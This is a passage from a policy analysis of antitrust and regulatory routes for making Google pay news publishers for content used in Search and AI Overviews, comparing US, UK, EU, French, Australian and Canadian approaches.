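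Madhavi Singh of Yale Law School and Fiona Scott Morton, a former chief economist of the Justice Department's antitrust division, have built a case against Google on this idea. *A Roadmap for a Monopolization Case Against Google* (Singh and Scott Morton, 2025) calls AI Overviews a decisive break from the old exchange of content for visits. Singh restated the theory two weeks after the September ruling. In *The Government Should Bring the Next Case Against Google for AI* (2026), Singh argues that Google acquires content for search indexing and, as a distinct use, for AI training and grounding. Singh says a publisher that wants its content indexed has to accept the AI uses too. On this view, Google ties two purchases together, and the newspaper is a seller facing a buyer with 89.2% of search queries.

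This avoids the problem of proving an agreement, at least if the plaintiff sues for monopolization. Under American antitrust law, a company can commit monopolization on its own, whereas reciprocal dealing requires two parties.

Treating Google as a dominant buyer of content also helps publishers establish standing. In *Helena*, the US District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that suppliers can sue when buyers form a cartel to push down the suppliers' prices. Google is a single company, not a cartel, but a newspaper suffers much the same injury when it gets nothing for its articles because it has only one important buyer. The injury also occurs in the market for content, where the newspaper plainly participates.

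Indexing and AI use are easier to separate than Search and AI Overviews are. Search engines indexed pages for decades without generating answers from them, and OpenAI pays for content without running a search engine that publishers depend on. This suggests that the two uses could have separate prices.

A judge might still object that Google doesn't buy content at all. Mehta wrote in March that Google generally does not pay to crawl, in money or in traffic. A publisher could answer that it is complaining about that zero price. People don't pay to use Google Search either, and Mehta still treated search as a market in the government's case.

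Harm to competition is harder to show. Mehta observed in *Helena* that Bing and DuckDuckGo can get the same news for their own AI products, so Google hasn't cut off its rivals' supply. A plaintiff could reply that Google has an unearned advantage over OpenAI and Amazon because it gets for free what they pay for. The plaintiff would need evidence that this advantage matters to competition, since content is only one of many costs.

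ICLE, a law and economics research center, would confine competition law to that question of rivalry among AI providers. It describes cases where publishers lose traffic but have little or no antitrust claim, such as when Google licenses content from only part of the industry. If Google bought the bridge story from one outlet, the other nine would lose readers even though Google hadn't forced them to do anything. ICLE is right about that case, so much of the harm to publishers would remain even if Singh's theory succeeded.

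Singh's argument has also become weaker. The claim that any publisher wanting to appear in Google's index must permit AI training and grounding is too broad, because Google-Extended already lets a site refuse training of future Gemini models without leaving Search. The claim fits AI Overviews much better, but if Google gives every American site the opt-out switch it is now testing, a publisher will have to argue mainly about past harm or show that using the switch affects its search traffic.

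The other serious obstacle is Google's right to refuse to deal. American courts seldom order even a monopolist to do business with someone, and they are reluctant to set the price. Google would present the dispute as publishers asking for better terms. Singh would say that Google is attaching a condition to dealing, which courts treat less leniently than a refusal to deal. It is uncertain which description a court would prefer.

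Singh wants the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission to bring the case. This makes sense because the government doesn't have to prove the kind of injury a private plaintiff does and can demand documents before it sues. But the government is still defending its earlier victory in the search case. The Justice Department and Google have both appealed and asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. A new case would be much weaker if the appeals court overturned the finding that Google illegally maintained its monopoly.

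### Britain, the European Union and France

British regulators can act on publishers' complaints without treating them as cases of tying or reciprocal dealing. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority gave Google a special legal status because of its power in search. This status lets the authority set rules for Google's conduct without first proving that Google broke the law. The authority identified too little choice for publishers, too little information about how Google uses their content, and poor attribution as problems. Google must now let publishers withhold their content from AI training and grounding, and the authority can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide revenue if it doesn't comply.

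According to a critical article in The Sling, an antitrust publication, these rules treat the relationship as basically sound but badly run. On this view, choice and attribution regulate how Google takes content without challenging the taking itself. The criticism is partly fair, since the rules do not require payment. But the first rule gives the newspaper in the example a separate right to refuse, which it needs in order to ask for a price. The British authority can also go beyond these rules by requiring fair and reasonable terms. If Google breaks an order on payment, the authority can make each side submit a final offer and then choose one of the two.

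The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 9 December 2025 under the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position. It is concerned that Google uses publishers' content in search results "without appropriate compensation" and that publishers can't refuse "without losing access to Google Search" (quoted in Davies and Cohen's submission to the British authority). The worked example has the same two elements. The European Publishers Council had filed one of the complaints that preceded the investigation. The investigation was still active in late October.

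French publishers also have a right under EU law to authorize some online uses of their articles, and France's competition authority has made platforms negotiate over that right. In 2024 the authority fined Google €250 million for breaking promises about those negotiations, and found that Google had used publishers' content for its chatbot without telling them. In July 2026 it ordered Meta to resume negotiating in good faith and hand over payment data within 15 days (Rijo, 2026, *Seven publisher groups ask EU, Canada to act on AI search summaries*). Google turned on AI Overviews and AI Mode in France on 22 July, and the French publishers' alliance APIG filed a complaint 20 days later.

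A French bill would help with a different problem, proving that an AI company used a particular work. It would create a legal presumption of use, so the developer would have to show it had not used the material, according to La Lettre's *Google lobbies against making AI firms pay for cultural content* (2026). The newspaper would no longer have to find its pool story among billions of training documents. The presumption would not set a price, and it would be worth money only where the law already required permission. Still, a company that can't disprove use has a strong reason to buy a license.

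Google is lobbying against the bill. Its managing director in France, Sébastien Missoffe, planned to meet members of parliament at an event in Paris on 24 November, days after the bill was due to return to the National Assembly. La Lettre describes the event as an effort to present Google as a partner to the creative industries. In the white paper, Google also offers partnership as its alternative to regulation.

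On 26 October seven publishers' associations from Europe and Canada asked the EU and the Canadian government to include a "firm commitment" to support independent media in the declaration of their summit in Montreal that week. The groups want publishers to be able to decide who uses their work, see how it is used and get paid. Rijo notes that their statement contained no figures, draft legal text or company names. Even if leaders had adopted the wording, it would not have obliged Google to do anything.

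### Four ways to arrive at a price

Governments have four main designs to choose from.

| Design | Who sets the price | What a small publisher gets | How a platform can avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary deals | The two companies, and in practice mostly the platform | A standard offer, or no offer | Offer little or nothing |
| Required opt-out that leaves search ranking untouched | The two companies, once the publisher can refuse | A right to refuse, and money only if its content is hard to replace | Use other outlets' reports of the same facts |
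| Compulsory bargaining | The two sides, or an arbitrator if they disagree | Little on its own, more in a group | Stop carrying news, or negotiate an exemption |
| Statutory license or levy | A tribunal or the legislature | A share set by formula, whatever its bargaining power | Dispute what counts as a use or as revenue, or lobby for a low rate |

Under a required opt-out, the government sets the terms of refusal but not the price. This approach suits publishers with exclusive reporting. Gondwe points out that many creators lack the knowledge, technical skill and bargaining power needed to refuse, while a large media company may have lawyers to do it.

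Compulsory bargaining goes further by giving the publisher access to an arbitrator. Australia introduced this in 2021 with final-offer arbitration, in which each side names a figure and the arbitrator must pick one. Suppose the newspaper asks for $4,000, Google offers $500 and the arbitrator thinks $2,000 is right. Google's offer is closer, so the newspaper gets $500. If it had asked for $3,000, it would have won. This makes extreme figures risky, which encourages both sides to settle.

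In Australia, Google and Meta made deals with about 30 news businesses, which the former head of the competition authority estimated at more than A$200 million a year. The arbitration rules have never applied to either company, because they only cover platforms the government designates, and it chose not to designate either one after seeing the deals. Large publishers did best, but some small ones got money by negotiating as a group. Meta refused to deal with the public broadcaster SBS, and in 2024 it announced that it wouldn't renew any of its agreements.

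Competition law usually bars competitors from bargaining as a group, since newspapers that agree on a price look like a cartel. Australia's competition authority allowed smaller publishers to bargain collectively. Almost every news publisher in Denmark joined one collective to negotiate with Google, Facebook and other platforms. The US Congress has considered an exemption for news publishers several times but has never passed one.

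Collective bargaining would solve the bridge problem, because the ten outlets could refuse together and ask for what their coverage as a whole is worth. But the group would have market power and could ask too much. Its largest members could also keep most of the money, so a regulator would need to watch how the group shared the payments.

A statutory license lets people use a work without permission if they pay a set fee. In the United States, once a songwriter has released a song, any band can record its own version if it pays a rate set by three federal judges. A levy is simpler because it doesn't require identifying individual uses. Since the 1960s, Germany has charged makers of recording equipment to compensate artists for the copies people make at home. In December 2025, an Indian government committee proposed a compulsory license for AI training, with royalties linked to developers'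 revenue.

A compulsory license or levy would be the best design for publishers that will never negotiate with Google, such as an abandoned recipe blog or a weekly newspaper with one reporter. But someone has to decide how to divide the money. Paying by number of journalists favors newspapers over recipe sites, paying by audience rewards celebrity gossip, and paying by use in AI answers has the same measurement problems as Google's own pilot. Under a license, publishers also lose the right to refuse use of their work, which a publisher with exclusive material might value more than the fee.

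### Canada's test

Canada copied the Australian approach in its Online News Act of June 2023, which required the largest platforms to bargain with news publishers whose work they made available. Platforms could avoid this requirement by carrying no news, and Meta began removing news from Facebook and Instagram in Canada that August.

A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a research group at two Canadian universities, found that Canadian news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on those two platforms. About 30% of the local outlets that had been active on social media had become inactive. Meta had calculated that it could do without news, and the law made it easy for the company to stop carrying it.

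Google also threatened to remove Canadian news from its search results. In November 2023 it instead agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation, to a single collective, in return for an exemption from compulsory bargaining. Parliament's budget office had estimated that platforms would pay C$329 million a year under the law. Canadian publishers got less than a third of that, all of it from Google, and lost most of their Facebook audience.

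Small publishers still got more of Google's money than they would have by negotiating separately. The collective divides it mostly by the number of journalists each outlet employs and caps the amount broadcasters can receive. But outlets generally need at least two journalists to qualify, so a newspaper with only one reporter may receive nothing.

Google and Meta reacted differently because Google needs news more. People use Facebook mainly for other things, but many go to Google to find out what has just happened. To answer questions about the pool with AI, Google needs a report from someone who was there. Withdrawing from news completely is therefore less attractive to Google than it was to Meta, although Google could drop one newspaper and use the council's minutes or a foreign outlet's summary of the local coverage.

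Google closed its news service in Spain from 2014 to 2022 in response to a payment law. In Australia, Canada and California, it made threats and ran limited tests that hid news from a small share of users. The newspapers in *Helena* overstated this when they alleged that Google had responded to payment laws in all four places by blocking news. Still, threats can be enough to stop a payment law. California's legislators dropped a payment bill in 2024 after Google agreed to contribute to a journalism fund.

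A government can charge platforms whether or not they carry news, which closes the gap Meta used because a platform saves nothing by removing news. Australia announced a plan like this in December 2024, after Meta decided to let its deals lapse. Large platforms would pay a charge and could deduct what they spent on agreements with publishers. But the charge would be a tax on a few American companies, and the US government could respond with tariffs.

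### Google's case against compulsion

Google's objections to compulsory payment are stronger than its critics usually allow. The first is about how much news is worth to Google. Between late 2024 and early 2025, Google removed European news publishers from the search results of 1% of users in eight EU countries. Google reported that these users used Search 0.8% less and that its advertising revenue from Search didn't change. If news earns Google nothing, there are no profits from news for an arbitrator to order it to share.

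This experiment is good reason to doubt the largest estimates of what Google owes, but it covered only a few months of ordinary search. Most people won't switch search engines over a few missing news links, though they might if the answers were out of date for years. The experiment is also weak evidence about grounding, where Google has chosen to pay some websites because their content is fresh.

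Google can also argue that payment laws hurt the publishers they are meant to help. Susan Athey, Markus Mobius and Jeno Pal found that after Google News closed in Spain, its users visited other news sites about 10% less. Small publishers lost most of those visits, while large ones lost very little. People go directly to newspapers they know well and use aggregators to find the rest. Together with Canada's experience, this is strong evidence against any law that a platform can escape by removing news, but much weaker evidence against an opt-out rule or a levy that the platform owes whether or not it carries news.

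Another objection to compulsory payment is that someone has to decide who counts as a news publisher. A government committee can reward friendly newspapers and leave out critical ones. Journalists may also hesitate to investigate a government or company that provides much of their income, which is a risk with voluntary Google deals too. A fixed formula with a broad definition of journalism reduces the risk of political favouritism, but it also directs money to some outlets of little value to the public.

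Google's most basic objection is that copyright leaves facts free for everyone to use. A law that makes Google pay to repeat the news about the pool gives the newspaper something close to ownership of that news. It is then hard to explain why a rival newspaper or a neighbor can repeat it for free, or why the council clerk who wrote the minutes gets nothing.

Supporters of payment can answer that reporting costs money even though facts are free, and that Google repeats the facts on a far larger scale than any neighbor could. That justifies supporting journalism, but not necessarily by pricing each fact. A levy that funds reporting fits this reasoning better than compulsory bargaining over individual articles, because it doesn't depend on anyone owning the news about the pool.

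These objections have little force against a separate right to refuse, which places little burden on Google, leaves the price to the market and doesn't require anyone to define journalism. The white paper already recommends "choice and control" for website owners, so Google would be inconsistent if it opposed a law requiring that choice in Search. If publishers could also bargain together, governments would find out fairly quickly how much of the low price came from Google's power and how much from many outlets covering the same story.
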